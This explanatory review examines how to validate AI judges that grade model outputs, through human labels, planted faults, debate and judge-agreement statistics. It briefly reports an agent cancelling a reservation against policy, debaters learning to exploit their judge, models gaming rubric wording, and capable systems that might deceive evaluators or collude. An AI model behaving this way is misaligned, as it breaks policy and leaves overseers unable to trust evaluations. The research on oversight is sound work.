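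Im ran agents through 2,160 conversations on 90 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini judged each conversation twice from its transcript, without seeing the correct outcome. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but its verdict matched the recorded outcome in only 56.2%. In nearly all the mismatches, the judge passed a conversation that had the wrong outcome. It passed 929 of the 1,007 such conversations. In one of them, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the conversation.

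The recorded outcome can also be wrong. Im and a colleague judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 of the conversations, without seeing the benchmark's answers. With the sample weighted to represent the full set, the recorded outcome matched their verdict 81.8% of the time. The judge matched it 58.4% of the time, and a program that passed everything would have matched it 56.8% of the time. In 11.2% of conversations, they accepted what the outcome check had failed, so some of the verdicts counted as the judge's mistakes were correct.

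The most striking result concerns 11 conversations in which the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, or 10 of them when it received the full transcript instead of a shortened one. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing two facts: whether the task called for a change, and whether one occurred. But the rule could hardly have missed any, because Im selected these cases partly by the same comparison. A fairer test uses all 53 conversations in which the people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. It should also count how many fully correct conversations each evaluator fails:

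| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, full transcript | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript and policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Recorded outcome | 11 | 40 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught more of the wrong decisions than the rule did, but it also failed more good conversations. With the policy document in its prompt, it caught nearly all the wrong decisions but failed 40 of the 55 good conversations. The rule mostly missed cases in which the agent was right to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time. The rule is narrow, but it is cheap to run and rarely raises a false alarm, so a developer could use it alongside a judge, though Im didn't test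 that combination.

The rule works only if someone decides in advance whether each task calls for a change. Im ran every task 24 times, so 90 decisions covered all 2,160 conversations. Because people make these decisions before seeing a transcript, a polite one can't sway them. But a company can do this only for requests it has foreseen, and a record of what happened is not enough to determine whether the policy allowed it. The two annotators agreed poorly on policy compliance (kappa 0.31), even after meeting to align their criteria. None of the automatic evaluators matched their final labels better than a program that always answered "compliant".

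### Planted faults

A developer can also create the ground truth by planting a fault, then check whether the judge notices it. Gupta and colleagues, who also compared the judge with human labels, did this with Bloom, Anthropic's tool for measuring model behaviour. They gave Claude models instructions that produced ten unusual behaviours, such as forming an emotional bond with the user. Bloom held 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its normal counterpart, and the judge scored them without seeing the instructions.

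For nine of the ten behaviours, the altered model clearly scored higher than the normal one. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read those transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference for the judge to detect. They couldn't have learned this from the scores alone, because a judge that couldn't recognise self-promotion would have produced the same result.

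The test shows that the judge's scores respond to the behaviour, but not that it classifies individual conversations correctly. A judge that scored every conversation two points too high could still separate the altered model from the normal one, while greatly overstating how often the normal one misbehaves. The result also depends on which model conducts the conversations. For one behaviour, growing steadily more peppy, the same judge scored the altered and normal models about six points apart with most of the models that conducted the conversations, but only about one point apart with GPT-5.

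Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. A model that has been told to behave strangely will probably do so often and openly, while a fault that arises in training may be rare, mild or limited to unusual situations. Developers also can't plant faults they haven't thought of.

A developer can plant faults in a program to estimate how many real ones a judge misses, but the estimate depends on whether real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose the judge finds 90% of the faults planted in a large program and also reports 45 others, which programmers confirm are real. If real faults are as easy to find, the program had about 50 and the judge missed about 5. If the judge finds only 45% of real faults, the program had about 100 and the judge missed about 55, even though it still found 90% of the planted ones.

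One way to investigate the difference between planted and spontaneous errors is to test the judge on both. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to hard problems in which experts marked the errors. Experts wrote some of the flawed solutions on purpose, for graduate-level science questions. Others contain errors that language models made by themselves, for example on medical questions chosen because they were likely to cause mistakes. If a judge does well on the planted errors and badly on the spontaneous ones, planted errors are probably a poor guide to its performance in use. However, the subjects also differ, so they may explain some of the gap.

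Developers can also use the collection to check whether a judge rejects a solution for the right reason. A judge might fail a program because the code looks untidy, and be right only because untidy programs in the sample often have bugs. It would then pass a tidy program with a serious bug. Recchia and colleagues therefore have the judge explain the error and compare its explanation with the expert's. One part of the collection consists of arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but misidentify the error, and the judge has to notice this. A Claude model compares the explanations, so a developer who relies on the comparison has a second judge to validate.

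### Experts who can only rule answers out

On some questions no single expert knows the right answer, but several can each rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a system's accuracy from these ruled-out answers.

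Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the developer learns the correct answer; otherwise, the developer can rule out one of the K − 1 wrong answers, each of which was equally likely to be ruled out.

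A system that answers correctly never chooses the ruled-out option, and a system that answers wrongly chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1). If A is the system's accuracy and q is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option, then

1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, if specialists rule out one of four options on each of 300 questions, and the system chooses the ruled-out option on 20 of them, q is 280/300 and the estimated accuracy is 80%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, even though nobody knows the answer to any of the questions.

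A "no" gives less information than a full answer. To reach the same precision, a developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" labels, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and 80% accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Some specialists will say "yes", which gives a full answer, and the developer can combine both kinds of label. With four options, 400 questions should produce about 100 full answers and 300 ruled-out options. For a system that is 80% accurate, these together give about the same precision as 186 full answers.

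To check a judge, the developer can compare this estimate with the average score the judge gives the same system. The difference is an estimate of the judge's bias, though it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula without real specialists, by generating ruled-out options from benchmarks with known answers. With 300 ruled-out options on a medical exam, the estimate averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as the accuracy measured with the full key. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the estimate averaged 77.0%, close to the measured 78.0%, but its standard deviation across runs was 12.5 points.

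Real specialists would make mistakes, unlike the simulated ones, and the formula multiplies those errors. If 2% of the ruled-out options are in fact correct, the estimate for a system that is 80% accurate falls to about 76% with four options and about 66% with ten. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling biased or mistaken labels, but those methods need a rough estimate of how often the specialists are wrong. A developer could get one by asking all K specialists about a small sample of questions. Exactly one specialist should say "yes" to each question. If none does, either someone has made a mistake or the right answer isn't on the list.

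The method also requires a fixed list of options. Some open problems can take this form. When a large online service fails, for example, the options are its components, and the engineers responsible for each one can say whether the fault lies there. Essays and research plans usually can't be judged this way, because there is no list of possible answers to rule out.

### People with AI assistance

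AI can also help people label answers that are too hard for them alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters had to mark 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote.

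People still did better than the AI where its confidence was low. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave the same verdict as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human labels for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

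The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was correct, and they did no worse than without help when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in helping people who can see the output of an AI they know is usually, but not always, correct.

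With evidence-assisted labels for the difficult sentences, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the assisted raters worked later than the unassisted ones and could have taken part before. In a third round, raters from the same pool reached 82.7% without assistance, up from 75.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate. Assistance that works for beginners may therefore need to be replaced as they learn.

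Assisted labels can inflate agreement when the developer uses them to validate the same AI that provided the help. If a judge is right 80% of the time and raters are right 70% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 62% of items. If the raters see the judge's verdicts and adopt half of them without thinking, their accuracy rises to 75%. But their agreement with the judge rises to 81%, although the judge is no better. Raters with 75% accuracy and independent errors would agree with it only 65% of the time. The assistance should therefore come from a different model, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

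The gold labels in the study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues came from other, more careful human raters. The experiment therefore shows that AI can help ordinary raters get closer to careful ones, but not what would happen on sentences that careful raters get wrong.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge only has to follow the argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. One defended a true claim and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

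People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. They started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which could be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

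Debate helped, but labels that are only 57.6% accurate are of little use for validating a judge. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points, so the result can't be distinguished from guessing. If errors are independent, a perfect judge would agree with these labels 57.6% of the time and a judge with 90% accuracy would agree 56.1% of the time. Detecting that 1.5-point difference would take many thousands of labels. Weighting and combining several people's votes raised accuracy to 65.3%, still far below that of a gold label.

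Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were more accurate before any debate than people were after one, although in these runs the researchers hadn't first given the models false beliefs. When several AI judges of the same kind discussed a debate, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

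Debate also becomes less reliable once the debaters learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained debaters. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI as the judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less exploitation of the training signal than ordinary AI feedback did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. Success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

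### Judges compared only with each other

A developer with no labels can still learn something about the accuracy of several judges from how often they agree. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers without knowing the correct answers. The idea is that accurate observers should agree often, because they are all responding to the same facts.

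In the simplest case, half of the answers are good, each judge is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad answers, and the judges' errors are independent. The earlier formula for agreement between a judge and a rater then also holds for two judges with accuracies a and b, and is easier to use in this form:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The quantity 2a − 1 measures how far a judge is above chance, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection. With three judges, the developer observes three agreement rates and has three unknown accuracies. If judges A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third leaves only A's term:

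(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Two judges wouldn't be enough, because a single agreement rate fits many pairs of accuracies. Even with three, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the developer has to assume the judges are mostly right.

The simple formula fails badly if judges favour one verdict. Imagine that 90% of answers are good and three judges each pass 95% of answers at random. Any two of them agree 90.5% of the time, so the formula puts their accuracy at 95%. They are right 86% of the time, and only because most answers are good. Dawid and Skene's full method can avoid this mistake because it uses the frequency of every combination of verdicts to estimate separate error rates for good and bad answers.

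Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose that A and B are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, perhaps because one was trained on the other's outputs. C is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. A and B always agree with each other, and each agrees with C on 66% of items. The formula then gives:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
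|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 100% |
| C | 90% | 66% |

Judge C is the best of the three but looks like the worst because it disagrees with A and B, which copy each other. A majority vote would have the same problem, since A and B always outvote C.

Real models do make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. The measure also takes into account whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it. Among the popular models tested, more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes.

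Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was the more accurate of the two on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Models that resembled a judge might have scored higher because they were more accurate, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score fell but remained significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

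These models are now old, and stronger judges make fewer mistakes. But if a growing share of the remaining mistakes is common to all of them, agreement between judges becomes less informative about those mistakes.

Adding more judges can expose some shared errors. Four judges give six agreement rates for four unknown accuracies, so if two of the judges copy each other, there may be no set of accuracies that matches all six rates. This check can't detect a mistake that all the judges make. The raters in the earlier example who all misjudged the same 15 items were 80% accurate but agreed with each other about 91% of the time. The formula would put the accuracy of judges like them at 95%, and the agreement rates would stay consistent with that figure however many such judges the developer added.

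*ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' research ability, compared two judges without human labels. A DeepSeek model and a Qwen model each marked the same 9,874 checklist items pass or fail, and they agreed on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. Most items were easy passes, though, and of the 1,831 items that at least one judge failed, both failed only 61%. Qwen passed 648 items that DeepSeek failed, while DeepSeek passed only 67 that Qwen failed. The counts can't show whether Qwen is too lenient or DeepSeek is too strict. *ARE-bench* names independent human labels as the next step. These would have to include some of the 9,159 items on which the judges agreed, since they may both be wrong.

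## Do people remain the ultimate standard once the judge does the grading?

A developer who uses an automated judge every day may have people label only a small sample each month. Many would still say that humans are the standard, but they could mean that people write the judge's criteria, that human verdicts settle disputes with the judge, or that people can stop relying on the judge. These don't always go together. A company could let a judge write its own criteria and still be able to switch it off, or write the criteria itself and never check a verdict.

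High agreement shows only that the judge gave nearly the same verdicts as certain raters on certain items. It doesn't show who wrote the criteria, whose verdict would stand in a dispute, or whether anyone would act if the judge and the raters later began to disagree.

Those who think the standard stays human can compare the judge to a shop's scale. The scale weighs everything customers buy, but an inspector approved it after testing it with known weights and can take it out of service if it fails a later test. On this view, a judge has authority only because its verdicts matched people's, and it should lose that authority if they stop matching. But the inspector relies on a known weight rather than a personal sense of heaviness, and that weight is the same at every inspection, whereas human labels can change from one test to the next.

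### Who writes the criteria?

People often work out their criteria while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build evaluators for a language model. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to mark outputs as good or bad, and chose the automatic checks that best matched their marks.

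Grading changed the participants' criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that included anything other than proper nouns, but later wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant wondered whether the model could list Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

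Criteria drift can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 30 of 100 answers include one item that isn't a proper noun, with 15 in each half of the sample, and a rater fails the first 15 but accepts the last 15. A judge that applies the rater's final rule perfectly will disagree with 15 labels and have an agreement rate of 85%. The rater could fix this by regrading the first half. One participant in the study instead twice failed an output only to be consistent with earlier grades.

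Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if they had more time, because the participants adapted their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model's outputs will be different. That is plausible, but the participants had only 40 minutes with the tool and never used their evaluators in a live product.

Revised criteria aren't always better. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds of grading, but not necessarily more accurate. They often confused one criterion with another, and tended to judge credibility by how many sources an answer cited, not by whether the sources were authentic or relevant.

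A criterion can also change in meaning while its wording stays the same. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how a model in training can learn to satisfy a criterion's wording while violating its intent. For example, "cites sources" may be a good sign of a careful answer until the model learns to add irrelevant citations to everything. The survey suggests rescoring a fixed set of answers during training and comparing the new scores with the original ones. This can reveal a change in how the judge applies the criterion, but it can't reveal a new trick the model has learned, because the old answers don't contain it.

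Developers can also have a language model propose the criteria for a task, as Ryan, Zhang and colleagues do in *AutoMetrics* (2025). Their system adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48, then weights all the criteria and metrics to predict fewer than 100 human ratings. They measured success with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and, if there are no ties, equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders. On product descriptions, the system's τ with human ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary judge using the same language model. On code suggestions, it was only 0.15, compared with 0.03.

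With this method, people's ratings remain the standard even though people didn't write the criteria. The system reports each criterion and its weight, so a developer can reject any criterion that predicts the ratings for a bad reason.

Even when people write the criteria, the judge may not follow them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the MT-Bench paper, tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of each criterion and leaving the answers unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that probably doesn't explain most of the failures. A judge like this can match human labels because its default standard for a good answer happens to resemble the raters'. If a company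 changes its policy and rewrites the criteria, the judge may keep grading by the old ones.

### Who settles a dispute?

Search-engine researchers have argued since 2023 about whether language models can replace the people who label documents as relevant. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, argue for using models, based on their experience at Microsoft's Bing. They treat the person who typed the query as the standard, because that person knows what the search was for. A hired rater can only guess, so the rater is wrong when the two disagree.

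Bing collected judgments from employees, contractors and members of the public about results for their own searches, producing about 2.5 million pairs in which one result was better than the other. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers at predicting these judgments, compared with 24% for Microsoft employees and 19% for the best crowd workers. GPT-4 also cost a twentieth as much as typical crowd workers. These figures are Microsoft's own, and Thomas and colleagues note that they depend on the company's contracts and training.

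Bing still checks the model against people. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the items it recently labelled, and a team investigates any change in how often or in what way the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors, so the assessors' labels aren't automatically treated as correct.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, argue against replacing human assessors with LLMs. They were responding to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), which compared an automated judge called UMBRELA with human assessors at TREC, NIST's series of search contests. Rankings of 75 systems based on UMBRELA's labels and on human labels had a τ of 0.89, so they ordered only about one pair of systems in 18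 differently. The study concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well systems perform. Clarke and Dietz had both contributed to *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which advised against abandoning human assessors even though GPT-3.5's labels ranked search systems much as people's did.

Among the top 20 systems, however, Clarke and Dietz found a τ of only 0.51, which means that UMBRELA and the assessors ordered nearly one pair in four differently. These are the systems that researchers most need to compare. But similar systems are harder to rank, and the assessors had labelled only 27 queries, so two groups of people might also have disagreed about many of these pairs.

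Their stronger evidence comes from systems that use a judge themselves. They entered a system that used GPT-4o to grade documents and put the best-graded ones first. It came 5th on UMBRELA's labels but 28th on the assessors'. They then simulated every system sorting its results by UMBRELA's labels. The systems' scores on the assessors' labels improved too, so UMBRELA was useful for finding relevant documents. But its labels no longer showed which system was better. Among the top five systems, τ was −0.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the assessors'.

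The simulation is an extreme case, because the systems sorted results by the same labels UMBRELA used for grading. It is still a good argument against letting systems use the judge that grades them. It doesn't prove that the independent labels have to come from people, since a different model could also expose the inflated scores if it didn't share UMBRELA's mistakes. Clarke and Dietz have another reason for requiring people. Search engines exist to serve people, so "only humans can provide a gold standard for the evaluation of usefulness".

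Thomas and colleagues could accept that sentence, because their gold standard also comes from people. The two sides disagree mainly about whose judgments should be the standard. In an older TREC collection that Thomas and colleagues used, the assessors had written the queries themselves, so their labels also met Bing's definition of gold. But *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which an automated process turned groups of related queries into longer requests. No searcher had written these requests, so the assessors had to work out what an imaginary searcher would want, much as a model would.

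The organisers kept human assessors in 2025 and used models alongside them. Model and human labels produced similar rankings of whole systems but often disagreed on single documents. None of the 37 submitted sets of relevance labels agreed with the assessors' five-point grades more than 34% of the time, and the highest kappa was 0.21. The models' labels may be adequate for comparing systems, but they seem too unreliable to settle a dispute about one document.

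There is less reason to defer to people on factual questions. If an assessor says that a document doesn't mention a treaty's date and the judge points to the line where it does, the assessor is wrong. Soboroff's argument about answer keys implies that a developer who always sides with the assessor could never discover that the judge is more accurate. Human verdicts should settle disputes about what those people want or about rules that are theirs to interpret, and the better evidence should settle the rest.

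### Judges certified by other judges

Developers often replace their judges, and comparing a new judge with the old one is cheaper than comparing it with people. Suppose new judge A matches old judge B on 90 of 100 items, and B matches people on 90 of the same 100. A can differ from people only where A differs from B or B differs from people. There are at most 20 such items, so A is guaranteed to match people on only 80 of the 100. If the items are graded pass or fail and the two sets of disagreements are independent, the earlier formula for a judge and a rater gives 82% agreement between A and people.

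Each further replacement can lower the guaranteed agreement by another ten points. By the fifth judge in such a chain, the guarantee is only 50%, the agreement expected from a coin toss on pass-or-fail items.

Even the 80% guarantee requires both comparisons to use the same items. But if people have labelled those items, the developer can compare A with people directly and doesn't need B. More often, the developer compares A and B on unlabelled answers from a new system. If B's agreement with people has fallen to 70% on those answers, A's could be as low as 60%.

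Models tend to agree with each other more than with people. They did so in nearly all cases in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essay marking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of judges can become more consistent while moving away from human judgment, for example if each judge scores fluent answers above accurate ones.

### Human labels made with AI help

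The human labels at the start of such a chain may also come partly from a model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 annotators, most of whom tagged the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4, in one of three formats, and others saw no suggestions:

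| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts tagged "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

GPT-4's tags were the same in both columns, so its higher F1 score came entirely from the change in the human labels. People followed the suggestions even when the screen labeled them as AI-generated. They also felt more confident in their answers. A human baseline wouldn't have exposed the problem, because seeing the same suggestions also made people agree more with each other.

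Some of the suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had missed, and experts might have rejected more of the bad ones than crowd workers did. The study has no independent reference for checking how many of the changes were improvements. But labels made this way show that people will accept the model's verdict, not that they would have reached it themselves. In a study of vaccination, these labels would have made a rare reason for getting vaccinated look nearly five times as common.

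Raters may also use AI without telling anyone. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. The paper also cites estimates that about a third of crowd workers use language models for such tasks. Those figures are for written answers, and the rate for ratings could be quite different. Raters have less reason to use AI because choosing a label takes less effort than writing a paragraph, but AI use is also harder to detect in a label because it has no writing style.

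Suppose a judge agrees on 70% of items with raters who work alone, but a third of the raters copy their labels from a model that agrees with the judge on 95%. The measured agreement will be about 78%, so the developer will overestimate the judge's agreement with people by about eight points.

### Who can withdraw the judge's authority?

People could keep the power to replace a judge even on questions where its verdicts are better than theirs. Some safety researchers want people to remain involved in evaluation no matter how capable AI becomes. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who also worked on the fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even after careful thought, that action doesn't fit human values. They also warn that capable systems could learn to deceive their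 evaluators or collude with each other. A judge with the same faults as the system it grades may approve the behaviour that people most need to know about.

Another reason is accountability. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a tool in which an expert reads answers without knowing which systems wrote them, and marks the information that a good answer must, should or shouldn't contain. A language model then turns these notes into clear questions and checks every answer against them. If someone disputes a score, the developer can trace it to a particular point and to the expert who considered it important. Dietz prefers this to having people review an AI's proposals, because reviewers under time pressure tend to approve them. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz doesn't report a test of whether it makes scores more accurate.

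In a published exchange with Bridgers and colleagues, a commenter argued against relying on people this way because their answers depend on context and framing. The commenter added that a human committee is "a physical system that can be predicted", so if an AI could predict its verdict accurately, the committee wouldn't need to meet and the AI would have less opportunity to manipulate its members. Bridgers and colleagues asked in reply how anyone would know the predictions were accurate without some human input. They accepted that people could do less once tests had shown the AI to be accurate, but expected some checking to continue because values change.

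That reply is a good reason to keep testing the AI's predictions against real people, though it doesn't require people to decide every case. Even accurate predictions would miss anything the committee overlooked.

In practice, people may find it hard to use their power over the judge. A check of its agreement with them covers one sample, one date and one range of systems. The provider may later update the underlying model, or a colleague may make the instructions stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies both kinds of change, either of which can leave a developer who sees scores fall unsure whether the system has got worse or the judge has become harsher. Bing checks for such changes by regularly relabelling a fixed set of queries. The labels should stay the same from day to day, so if they change, the labelling process has probably changed.

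The developer also usually decides whose opinion counts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, advises each company to find one "principal domain expert" and refine the judge until it agrees with that person. The expert might be a psychologist for a mental health assistant, or the founder in a small company. One person can apply criteria more consistently than a committee, and the guide advises companies that rely on their leaders for this role to check the leaders' assumptions against user feedback. But the test still measures agreement with someone the company chose, and the assistant's users may have no say in the criteria, the threshold or whether the judge stays in use.

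Cost makes it even harder to withdraw a judge. At Bing's prices, labels from typical crowd workers cost 20 times as much as the model's, and labels from employees cost 160 times as much. A company that has built its development process around cheap labels may keep a judge it no longer trusts because it can't afford human labels.

### Keeping the delegation revocable

People keep authority over a judge only if they can regularly discover its errors and act on them. For each new system, they therefore need a fresh sample with enough human labels to measure the judge's errors on it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring the judge's agreement with people, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends revalidating the judge whenever the provider updates the model. Raters should also reconsider the criteria when they see the new system's answers.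 If they change a criterion, they need to relabel the earlier items in the sample.

The raters have to be independent of the judge. They should record their verdicts before they see the judge's or any other AI suggestions, and the developer should check whether they use AI on their own. They should also be independent of the team whose system is being tested, because a team that picks the raters and sets the threshold after seeing the results can get almost any judge approved. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before the test. The judge shouldn't help build the systems it grades. If it does, the final comparison between systems should rest on the human labels.

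People also need a way to overrule the judge. Suppose a hospital uses a judge to check an assistant's replies to patients, and decides in advance to suspend it if doctors find serious errors in more than 5% of the replies it passes. In the next sample of 100 passed replies, doctors find 15 with serious errors. The hospital suspends the judge, has doctors check replies until a replacement passes the same test, and corrects the scores it reported using the judge. If the judge's supplier disputes some of the 15, specialists can examine the medical evidence without knowing who gave which verdict. This works only if the hospital still has enough doctors who can check replies, and regular sampling helps keep them in practice.
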